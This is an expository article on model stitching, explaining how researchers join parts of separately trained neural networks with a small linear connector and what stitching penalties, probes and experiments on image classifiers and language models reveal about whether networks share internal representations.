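# Model stitching and what it shows about one neural network reading another's hidden states

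## What does it mean for one network to read another's hidden states?

Model stitching is a technique for comparing trained neural networks. A researcher joins the first part of one network to the last part of another with a small trained connector, then measures how well the hybrid does the second network's task. The first part passes its hidden state, also known as an activation, through the connector to the last part. A hidden state is the list of numbers a network holds partway through processing an input. If the hybrid does well, the second network can evidently use what the first one computed. Researchers disagree about how much more a good result shows.

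Researchers first studied this question in image classifiers and later in language models. Several groups now use one language model to describe another's hidden states in plain words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic used when it examined its model Claude Opus 4.6 for safety problems before release. These descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. Stitching is the simpler case because a stitched classifier outputs a label that anyone can mark right or wrong, and researchers have about ten years of experience with it.

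### Layers, hidden states and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before and computes a new one for the layer after. In the plainest design the computation is

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming vector, W is a grid of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Each entry of h is the output of one neuron, and h as a whole is the hidden state at that layer. Training adjusts W and b in every layer until the network's final outputs are good. Nobody decides along the way what any given neuron should stand for.

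Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and start each token off with a vector called an embedding. Each layer takes its input from the token's vector by a linear projection and adds its result back in. The running total, the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel the layers share. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold a good deal about the words before it. For a transformer, "hidden state" usually means the residual stream at one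 layer for one token.

In a stitching experiment, the sender is the network that supplies the hidden state, and the receiver is the network that takes it in. The researcher freezes both, leaving their weights unchanged. Fine-tuning the receiver, which means training it further with the new input, would spoil the test because a receiver with enough freedom to change can adapt to almost anything. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that full fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained sender from one with random weights.

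A linear probe is a simpler tool that also keeps the network frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier at each layer to predict an image's category from that layer's hidden state. They compare probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

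That result arises because information becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth. The amount of information does not increase, since a layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw image data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone standing near the lion. So whether a hidden state "contains" a fact depends partly on what is used to extract it.

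A successful probe also does not show whether the network uses the fact. Alain and Bengio found that in a small digit classifier, layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Why copying the numbers across fails

Two networks can do the same job with hidden-state vectors of the same length, but copying one network's vectors into the other without a connector fails even in the most favourable case.

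Take a receiver with two hidden neurons. The first measures how stripy an animal in a photo is, and the second measures whether it has hooves. The next layer computes a tiger score, stripes minus twice hooves, and the network answers "tiger" when the score is positive. Now take a sender with the same two features in the opposite order: hooves first, stripes second. Its own next layer has its weights in the opposite order too, so it classifies every photo exactly as the receiver does. A third network holds the same features rotated by 45 degrees, so that each of its two numbers is a blend of stripes and hooves. Here is the score that the receiver's later layer computes from each version:

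| Photo | Receiver's own state | Swapped state, copied in | Rotated state, copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 0), score 1 | (0, 1), score −2 | (0.71, 0.71), score −0.71 |
| Horse | (0, 1), score −2 | (1, 0), score 1 | (−0.71, 0.71), score −2.12 |

With the swapped state, the receiver gets both animals wrong. With the rotated state, it misses the tiger and gets the horse right by luck. Both states keep all the information, and a linear map can repair each one. For the swap, the map exchanges the two numbers. For the rotation, it turns the vector back by 45 degrees, replacing (a, b) with 0.71 × (a + b, b − a). The receiver then has (1, 0) for the tiger and (0, 1) for the horse, and its later layer works as before.

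The swap generalises to networks of any size, as *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) shows algebraically. Let P be a matrix that reorders neurons. Reordering a layer's weights and offsets turns its hidden state h into Ph. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the transpose of P cancels the change, because PᵀP is the identity matrix, so the output is the same for every input. This works with ReLU because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a layer of M neurons therefore has M! equivalent orderings, which is 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. Training does not favour any one ordering, so two networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with the same one. Bansal and colleagues note that plugging one network's states straight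 into another fails even when the networks differ only in neuron order.

The rotated horse in the table has a negative entry, which a ReLU neuron can never output. For ReLU layers, the changes that preserve the network's function are mainly reorderings and rescalings, such as doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights that use it. A transformer's residual stream allows rotation too. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This implies that the stream's individual coordinates should have no special meaning. In practice they have some, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Copying hidden states from one model to another still wouldn't work, because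 even if both models have special coordinates, nothing makes those coordinates correspond to the same features.

The connector in a stitching experiment, called the stitching layer, is usually linear because a linear map can undo a swap of units, a rotation or a rescaling, but is too weak to do much of the task itself. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader version of this argument, that the next linear layer could reverse any invertible linear change to a hidden state, so perhaps two states that differ only by such a change should count as the same.

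The toy example makes the linear map's task easier because both networks hold the same two features. Networks from separate training runs may not share features. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) starts from the premise that models trained under different conditions will not have interchangeable internal states, even when they process the same text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested maps between real language models. Among models that generate text, mapped states were close enough to the correct ones for the researchers to match them well above chance. When the researchers inserted mapped states into a receiver and let it write, the transfer met their criterion in one of three pairs of models, so a mapped state can be close to the correct one without the receiver being able to use it.

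### Three claims that go by the name of reading

When researchers say that one network reads another's hidden states, they may be making any of three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

In the weakest sense, one network reads another's hidden states if the receiver performs well on the sender's mapped states. This is functional compatibility, and a single number is enough to test it. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes it as whether one model can use another's representations and keep some property of interest, such as its accuracy.

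A stronger claim is that the two networks' states capture the same facts about the input, which is informational similarity. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give this an exact form. Call the input X and the two hidden states Z₁ and Z₂. The states hold the same information about the input when

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

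This means that once you know either state, the other tells you nothing more about the input. Replacing X with the correct label Y gives the condition for holding the same information about the task. The label depends only on the input, so two states that hold the same information about the input must also hold the same information about the label. The converse fails because each network may discard different details that the task doesn't need. These definitions assume that the reader can extract any information a state contains. A linear stitching layer could fail to connect two states that hold identical information, for the same reason that the raw image data is no help in the lion example.

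The third claim is about the sender itself. Suppose a language model, the learned reader, describes the hidden states of another, the target model. A faithful report is a description that is true of the target model and depends on the target's hidden states. A correct description based only on general knowledge is not a faithful report, because the reader would have produced the same description for a different model.

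A stitched network can perform perfectly even when its two parts have learned entirely different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained a sender to classify plain patches of ten colours and stitched it into a receiver trained only to recognise grey handwritten digits. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own images and 100% when given the colour network's states, wherever the two networks were joined. The stitching layer was also trained and tested on colour patches, so none of its images contained a digit. It only had to map the state for red to one that the receiver classifies as "0", and do the same for the other nine colours. The setup is deliberately extreme, since ordinary stitching uses images from the receiver's own task, but it shows that a good score alone is not evidence that two networks share information.

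A less contrived case comes from systems in which one copy of a language model passes another its key-value cache, the vectors its attention layers store as they process a text. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) altered the cache before it reached the receiver. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, blanking the cache lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Swapping in the cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4, which is within the noise. So the receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. The cache could still carry content when the task required it. When only the sender had seen the facts that settled the answer, the main model tested scored 100% with the right cache and about 24% with one built from irrelevant facts. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*,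 Zhang and Emu (2026) found a mixed case on mathematics problems. Messages from the sender raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3, so the accuracy gain alone would overstate the effect of communication.

A reader can also pick up information about the input without reporting faithfully on the target's hidden states. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary Llama model the names of invented people it knew nothing about. They trained a version of the same model on made-up biographies of those people, then used it as the reader to answer questions about each person, such as their home country or favourite food, from the target's hidden states. A faithful reader would have scored zero, because the target didn't have these facts. The scores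 ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the question and the method. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had few possible answers, but neither a guess nor the reader's memory of the biographies is a report on the target. The reader very likely did get the names from the hidden states. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from a target's hidden states, and it did so with high fidelity when given the states for every token. The reader could therefore have learned from the hidden states whom the text was about and supplied the rest from its own training.

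Four kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Stitching experiments measure functional compatibility directly, by running a frozen receiver on a frozen sender's states. Similarity scores, the best known being centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the geometry of two networks' hidden states for the same inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, without feeding one network's states into the other. Soft prompts are sequences of trained vectors that researchers feed to a language model in place of word embeddings, and they show what a model does with vectors that match no word. Learned readers produce the descriptions in plain words, but they can confabulate. For example, given a state from a passage about a royal dynasty, the system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

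## How is a stitching experiment done, and what did the first ones find?

In a stitching experiment, the researcher cuts each network at a chosen layer. If the two networks have the same design, researchers usually cut both at the same depth so that the hidden states have the same shape. The hybrid consists of the sender's layers up to its cut, the stitching layer, and the receiver's layers after its cut. The researcher trains only the stitching layer, then runs the hybrid on held-out data (inputs not used in training) and compares its error with that of the full receiver network.

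### The stitching layer and its training

The early experiments used convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. Their hidden state for an image is a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position, so every position has a list of numbers, one per channel. The standard stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the list at each position by a matrix and adds an offset, using the same matrix and offset everywhere. It can mix channels but cannot move information between positions. The equivalent in a transformer is one linear map applied to each token's vector separately. If the sender's grids differ in size from the receiver's, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, first resize them by interpolation.

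These layers are small. Where both networks have 64 channels, the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18, a classifier often used in this work.

Researchers train the stitching layer in one of two ways. In task-loss matching, they run labelled images through the whole hybrid and adjust the stitching layer to reduce the error in its answers. The error signal passes back through the receiver's frozen layers, so the stitching layer learns whatever helps those layers answer correctly. Direct matching uses no labels. The researcher records both networks' hidden states for the same images and fits the map that brings the sender's states closest to the receiver's. With one state per row in the matrices H₁ (sender) and H₂ (receiver), the task is to find the matrix M that minimises

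‖H₁M − H₂‖

This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. Balogh and Jelasity compute it from a sample of only 100 images.

A map that reproduces the receiver's hidden states more closely can still be less useful, because the receiver's later layers depend on some features much more than on others. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), who introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, saw this in a related experiment. They fitted maps to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps trained on the classification task gave much lower classification error than maps fitted directly to the hidden states, even though the directly fitted maps reproduced those states more closely.

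### The stitching penalty

Bansal and colleagues give the score a formal definition. Let r be the sender's layers up to the cut, A the receiver, A_{>ℓ} the receiver's layers after layer ℓ, S the set of permitted stitching layers, and L the error on the task. The lowest error the hybrid can reach is

L_ℓ(r; A) = inf_{s ∈ S} L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r)

Here A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r is the hybrid: r runs first, then the stitching layer s, then the rest of the receiver. The symbol "inf" means the lowest value over all permitted choices of s. The stitching penalty is the difference between this error and the receiver's own:

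penalty = L_ℓ(r; A) − L(A)

If the receiver alone misclassifies 8% of the test images and the hybrid misclassifies 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or below means that the sender's layers work at least as well in the receiver as the layers they replaced. The published paper by Bansal and colleagues reverses the sign of this rule, describing a "non-negative" penalty as the good case. That must be a slip, because their appendix says the penalty is negative when the sender improves the receiver.

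When a receiver is stitched to itself, the hybrid can always equal the original if the permitted layers include the identity map, which changes nothing. The penalty as defined therefore cannot be above zero.

Some researchers instead report relative accuracy, which is the hybrid's accuracy divided by the receiver's. In the example above it would be 90/92, or about 98%. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure.

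The penalty is defined by the best possible stitching layer, but training may not find that layer, so a high penalty may only mean that training failed. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers from 50 random starting points and from 50 direct-matching solutions. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor results, while the direct-matching starts did consistently well.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe case with large modern vision models. The sender was DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and the receiver was SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. Stitching at layer 2 of 24 and training the stitching layer only on the task loss gave 25.1% accuracy on a set of satellite images. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's final hidden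 states, and then trained it on the task. The frozen networks were the same, so much of the original failure came from the training method. Mai and colleagues suspect that the error signal becomes less useful for training after passing back through so many frozen layers. A low penalty doesn't raise this problem, because training evidently found a stitching layer that works.

### Why the stitching layer has to be weak

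With a powerful enough stitching layer, almost any sender would pass the test. Lenc and Vedaldi explain why using two functions: φ turns an image into the sender's hidden state, and φ′ turns it into the receiver's. If φ is invertible, the image can be recovered from the sender's state. The map φ′ ∘ φ⁻¹ then turns any sender state into exactly the right receiver state by reconstructing the image and running the receiver's early layers on it. Such a map exists however different the two networks are, so its existence is no evidence that they are alike. A simple map that does the same job is much better evidence of similarity.

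Full fine-tuning gives the receiver the same kind of freedom, so it can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-164, a much deeper classifier, by freezing its first layers at their random starting weights and training all the later ones from scratch. Random layers preserve much of the image's information, so the later layers still have plenty to learn from.

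Linear probes avoid this problem, but they judge early layers poorly. Bansal and colleagues note that an early layer of a good network will almost always score worse on a probe than a late layer of a bad one, because the categories are not yet linearly separable in the early layer. Stitching tests an early layer fairly because the receiver's remaining layers do the rest of the processing.

The choice of permitted maps also determines which differences between networks make stitching fail. If S contained only reorderings of neurons, the earlier example's sender with swapped stripes and hooves would pass and the rotated one would fail. A 1×1 convolution can undo either change, but it can't repair a hidden state whose positions are scrambled. Bansal and colleagues also tried larger filters, up to 9×9, which combine neighbouring positions. The hybrids' test error hardly changed, so the results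 don't depend on using 1×1 filters.

To check that a linear stitching layer was weak enough, Bansal and colleagues stitched a ResNet-18 with random weights into a trained one. At late cuts the penalty was high, so the stitching layer could not make up for the sender's lack of training. At early cuts the penalty was low, and they conclude that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones. A likely reason is that a few random layers preserve most of the image's information, and the receiver still has most of its own layers left to process it. A low penalty at an early cut is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because an untrained sender gets a low penalty there too.

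Mai and colleagues used a stronger stitching layer, a small two-layer network, and tested on a task that neither model had been built for. The layer might therefore have improved the score simply by adapting to the new task. As a further control, they put the same layer into each model on its own, at the same depth, and trained it on the same data. The hybrids beat both self-stitched versions at every depth tested, which suggests that the two models contributed different strengths.

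### The first hybrids

Lenc and Vedaldi, at the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether separately trained networks capture the same visual information. They called their hybrids "Franken-CNNs", CNN being short for convolutional neural network. The receiver was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories and gets 43% of them wrong on its first guess. They used three senders of similar but not identical design. One had trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene) and one on a mixture of the two. They trained every stitching layer on ImageNet images. The table gives the hybrids' first-guess error on ImageNet:

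| Cut after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Connecting the networks without a trained stitching layer gave an error above 99%, about the same as guessing. Even the worst hybrid with a trained layer did far better.

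The error also grows with depth, and it grows fastest for the Places sender. Lenc and Vedaldi took this to mean that the first two layers hold a generic code for images, while the fifth is more specific to the task. The results at the top of the table should be treated with some caution, because Lenc and Vedaldi compared their hybrids with an untranslated copy and not with an untrained sender, the control used in later work. They therefore could not tell how much of the success at layer 1 depended on what the sender had learned. The bottom row is more informative, since a network trained on scenes had far less of what AlexNet's last layers needed than one trained on the same objects as AlexNet.

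### Same design, different starting weights

In 2021 two groups independently returned to stitching. Csiszárik and colleagues asked whether a network can do its task using the hidden states of a second network, which had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights and saw the training images in a different order. They used three architectures. They trained Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer network, and ResNet-20, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. They trained Inception V1 to label 40 yes-or-no attributes of the faces in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities.

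With task-loss matching, the ResNet-20 hybrids came close to the receiver's own accuracy at most cuts. The worst hybrid, cut straight after the first convolutional layer, still reached 80% relative accuracy. Wider versions of ResNet-20, with up to four times as many channels, did better. Direct matching was less reliable. It worked at almost every layer of Tiny-10 and in the middle of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other layers.

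On the face task, task-loss matching kept at least 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy at every cut. Csiszárik and colleagues then replaced the sender with an Inception network trained on ImageNet. The hybrid's accuracy relative to the receiver's fell gradually with depth, from 99.77% at the earliest cut to 97.02% at the last. These figures understate the loss because, for most of the attributes, one answer is much more common than the other. The researchers warn that always giving the more common answer would score 87.63% on the same scale. Measured from that baseline, the hybrid lost about 2% of the receiver's advantage at the earliest cut and about a quarter at the last. This pattern agrees with what Lenc and Vedaldi found for scenes and objects.

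If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, a good stitching matrix could be almost all zeros, with a single entry linking each neuron to its partner. Csiszárik and colleagues also pushed their stitching matrices towards that form by penalising non-zero entries. With direct matching, accuracy fell sharply once about 80 to 90% of the entries were zero. With task-loss matching, accuracy held up better but still declined as the matrices grew sparser. They conclude that a feature in one network is often a blend of several in the other, and that the two networks' neurons usually don't pair up one to one.

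### Different training, more training

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak covered a wider range of differences between sender and receiver. They began with pairs that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested several designs on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 at normal, half and double width, ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The hybrid's error stayed close to that of the original networks at every cut, increasing by up to 3%. Networks trained on entirely separate sets of images gave a similar result.

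They call two networks "stitching-connected" when every cut gives a low penalty. They conjecture that this holds for almost any two networks trained with the same procedure, at least for natural designs and data. This is not obvious, because a large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit its training images perfectly, and each could in principle reach its answers in a different way, for instance by memorising the images.

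A harder test used senders trained without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task made from unlabelled images, such as recognising that two altered versions of a picture come from the same original. Bansal and colleagues took three networks trained with such methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) and stitched them into a network trained on labelled ImageNet images. All four networks used the ResNet-50 design, and the penalty was at most 5%. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR networks and networks trained with labels could each serve as sender to the other, with penalties in the same range as between two label-trained networks with different starting weights.

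Other senders learned from worse labels. One learned only to tell animals from objects, and others learned from CIFAR-10 labels of which 10%, 50% or all were random. When stitched into a normally trained network, the first half of the sender's layers did about as well as the receiver's own, except where all the labels were random. Later layers did worse with poor labels, whereas training without any labels made little difference in these experiments.

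In the last group of experiments, the sender had some advantage over the receiver:

- **Data.** The receiver had trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A sender trained on 25,000 images reduced its error, and one trained on 5,000 made it worse, mainly at the middle layers.
- **Training time.** The receiver had gone through its training images 80 times. A sender that had gone through them 160 times reduced its error.
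- **Width.** A sender with more channels per layer improved a narrower receiver.

The frozen later layers of the weaker network performed better with the stronger sender's hidden states than with their own network's, even though they had not been trained on the stronger sender's states. They could have failed to use them. Bansal and colleagues imagine a network trained on few images that detects only simple features, such as the presence of sky, and one trained on many that detects only complex features, such as a blue eye. In that case, the weaker network's later layers would be unable to use the stronger network's features.

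The data experiment also suggested that some layers need fewer images than others. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 images, froze about half of its layers and trained the rest on the full set. This network came within 2% of the accuracy of one trained on the full set from the start.

### Why the direction matters

Wide senders improved narrow receivers, but narrow senders did not improve wide ones. This is because the penalty depends on whether the sender's state contains what the receiver's later layers need, and extra content does no harm. If the sender in the stripes-and-hooves example also records the animal's colour, a linear map can drop the colour and pass on the rest, so the sender works well with a receiver that uses only stripes and hooves. But if the receiver relies on colour and the sender doesn't record it, no map can supply it.

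Bansal and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme case, in which 1,000 random numbers are appended to a hidden state. The stitching layer can ignore them, so the penalty doesn't change. A symmetric similarity score such as CKA would fall, and it could not show which of two networks had the better representation. The drawback of the penalty is that it depends on the task. A sender with zero penalty on CIFAR-10 has what the receiver needs to sort those ten classes, but it might lack what another task requires.

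### The "Anna Karenina" reading

Bansal and colleagues use these results to argue that all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations, and that better networks have better versions of them. They call this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, which says that all happy families are alike. In this scenario, every good vision network would detect curves, for example, and the best ones would detect them more precisely. At the opposite extreme is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces its own incompatible representations, even when two networks perform equally well.

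The "Anna Karenina" scenario leads to two predictions that stitching can test. The first, which Bansal and colleagues call "all roads lead to Rome", is that good networks should be interchangeable however they were trained. The low penalties across starting weights, training sets and self-supervised methods fit this prediction. The second, "more is better", is that a stronger network's early layers should improve a weaker network. The experiments with data, training time and width fit this one, and they are perhaps more persuasive. If the two networks' representations were unrelated and the stitch only matched them tolerably, it would be unlikely to lower the receiver's error.

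For the networks tested, the evidence rules out the pure snowflakes picture, in which their internals are wholly incompatible. A linear map could join them even at late cuts, where the untrained sender failed. The support for the stronger claim is narrower than its wording suggests, because all the experiments used images and most compared networks of the same design. Bansal and colleagues also say that differences in training can affect later layers, and describe the networks as similar only "in a certain sense".

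The argument also depends on inferring similar representations from a low penalty. Bansal and colleagues make that inference almost by definition, because they take "stitching-connected" to mean having essentially equivalent internal representations. But they measured functional compatibility, and *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) cites later studies in which stitching succeeded even though the representations differed substantially.

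## If a stitched network works, do the two networks hold the same information?

Bansal and colleagues joined their networks at matching depths, where a low penalty naturally suggests similar representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also joined networks at mismatched depths. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of all 16. If stitching accuracy measures similarity, a layer should connect well to its counterpart, perhaps to the counterpart's neighbours, and badly to all other layers.

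Each sender layer worked when stitched into the receiver at the same relative depth or any earlier one. Feeding states from near the end of the sender into the receiver near its start gave close to 90% accuracy, not far below what the networks scored on their own. Stitching an early sender layer to a late receiver layer worked badly. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. It mostly vanished when either network was untrained, so the stitching layer alone does not explain it.

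This is puzzling because the early layers of a classifier hold fine detail about the image, and researchers usually assume that late layers have discarded most of it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The receiver may not need the detail. If the sender's late state already identifies the image as a frog, the stitching layer only has to pass on "frog". Or the stitching layer may produce states that lead the receiver to the right answer but don't resemble the ones it normally gets, which they call hacking. They checked for hacking by measuring how far the mapped states lay from the receiver's usual ones. The distances were mostly larger than for a directly matched stitch, but not by the many orders of magnitude they had predicted, and they called the result inconclusive. The two explanations are compatible, and later work supports both.

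### Colours, noise and birdsong

Smith and colleagues also built pairs of networks that they knew held different information. In the experiment with colour patches, the hybrid of a colour network and a digit network scored 100% at every cut. A sender with random weights gave the same score, because even an untrained network gives red and green patches clearly different states.

Next they removed the sender altogether and used no images. For each class, they drew one random vector with the shape of a hidden state and made thousands of samples by adding a little random noise to it. For an ImageNet classifier, this produced 1,000 clusters, one per class. They then trained a stitching layer to feed these clusters into a real classifier.

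They also stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognises ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound), using photographs from ten ImageNet categories. A last pair consisted of an ordinary ImageNet network, which relies heavily on texture, and a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have misleading textures that force a network to use shape. All the networks were ResNet-50s. The table gives each hybrid's accuracy in percent at six cuts, from the earliest to the last:

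| Sender and receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The last column is a demanding standard because it gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task or, for the Stylized network, the accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is higher. Random noise still beat it from the third cut onwards. The photographs beat it only at the last cut of the birdsong network, and the Stylized sender never did.

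The Stylized failure probably has little to do with shape and texture. The Stylized network classifies only 56% of its own images correctly, so its states are poorly separated, and a network stitched from them could hardly match the 76% that the receiver scores on easier images. Smith and colleagues give the same explanation and add that training the Stylized network better might change the result.

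In another experiment, they cut a single digit classifier, stitched it back to itself, and trained the stitching layer on labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for a "0" was "1". The stitched network learned the shifted labels almost perfectly at the later cuts and somewhat less accurately at early ones. The original classifier must represent a "0" and a "1" differently, or it could not tell them apart. A successful stitch therefore doesn't even show that the state the receiver gets means the same thing as the state the sender produced.

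### Why separated classes are enough

A little linear algebra explains most of these results. Suppose the sender's inputs fall into K classes. Average its hidden states within each class, and put the K averages side by side as the columns of a matrix M. Now choose K states that you would like the receiver to get, one per class, and make them the columns of a matrix R. The natural choice is the receiver's own class averages, which its later layers normally classify correctly. The stitching matrix S has to satisfy

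SM = R

If the columns of M are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, there is always a solution:

S = RM⁺, where M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

Setting S = RM⁺ works because M⁺M is the identity matrix when the columns of M are linearly independent, so SM = RM⁺M = R. The argument doesn't depend on what the classes are or what the inputs looked like. Linear independence is common when a hidden state has more numbers than there are classes, and even random vectors of that length are almost always independent.

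In an example with three classes, the sender has learned colours and the receiver has learned digits. The sender's average states for red, green and blue are (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The receiver's states have two numbers, (x, y), and its average states for "0", "1" and "2" are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). Its later layers score "0" as x, "1" as y and "2" as −x − y, then choose the digit with the highest score. If red is matched to "0", green to "1" and blue to "2", the formula gives a matrix S with rows (2, −2, 0) and (2, 0, −2). If red is matched to "1", green to "2" and blue to "0", it gives a matrix S′ with rows (−2, 0, 2) and (0, −2, 2).

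| Colour | Sender's state | After S | Answer | After S′ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0) | "0" | (0, 2) | "1" |
| Green | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2) | "1" | (−2, −2) | "2" |
| Blue | (0, 1, 1) | (−2, −2) | "2" | (2, 0) | "0" |

Both hybrids are perfect, and the other four ways of pairing colours with digits would work just as well. The pairing comes entirely from the labels used to train the stitching layer.

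Real states scatter around their class average. If a state differs from its average by e, the stitching layer maps it to a point offset by Se from the chosen receiver state, and the receiver still classifies it correctly as long as Se doesn't move it across a class boundary. A red patch with the state (1.1, 0.1, 0.9) lands at (2, 0.4), which is still a "0". The classes therefore have to form clusters that are tight compared with the gaps between them. Smith and colleagues tested this by widening their noise clusters. With a radius of 0.5, noise scored 99.7% in a digit classifier whose own accuracy was 98%. With a radius of 1.0 it scored 96.0%, so the same random noise can pass or fail depending only on how tightly it is clustered.

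The derivation lets S mix every number in the hidden state. A 1×1 convolution can do this only at the last cut, where ResNet-50 has reduced the image to one vector of 2,048 numbers, more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At earlier cuts, the convolution applies the same small matrix at every position in the grid, and usually no exact solution exists. This may be partly why noise failed at the first two cuts. Smith and colleagues think slightly longer training might have made noise work there too.

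On this account, late sender layers fit into early receiver layers because late layers separate the classes best. Smith and colleagues describe the stitching layer and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe". A successful stitch then shows roughly the same thing as a successful probe, which is that the sender's states separate the classes and that a limited decoder can read them off.

### What a defender of stitching can reply

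Bansal and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on images from the receiver's own task, with the usual labels. The experiments with colour patches, noise, birdsong and shifted labels instead give the stitching layer a task foreign to the receiver, with labels that pair inputs and answers in a new way. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this departure, which they made to ensure that the sender's states could not contain anything the receiver was trained to use.

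Their first experiments do follow the rule. They use images in which each digit always has the same background colour, so either shape or colour gives the answer. One network had trained on digits with random backgrounds and could rely only on shape. Another had trained to name the background colour behind random digits and could rely only on colour. Either network could have come from ordinary training on the matched images, since both classify them almost perfectly. The shape network alone scored 97.8% on them. With the colour network as sender and the shape network as receiver, the stitched network scored 99.9% when cut before the first residual block, and stayed above 97.8% at the later cuts. With the roles reversed, it scored 100%.

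The critics worry about this in practice because neural networks often learn shortcuts, cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them could look fully compatible with one that recognises the animals themselves.

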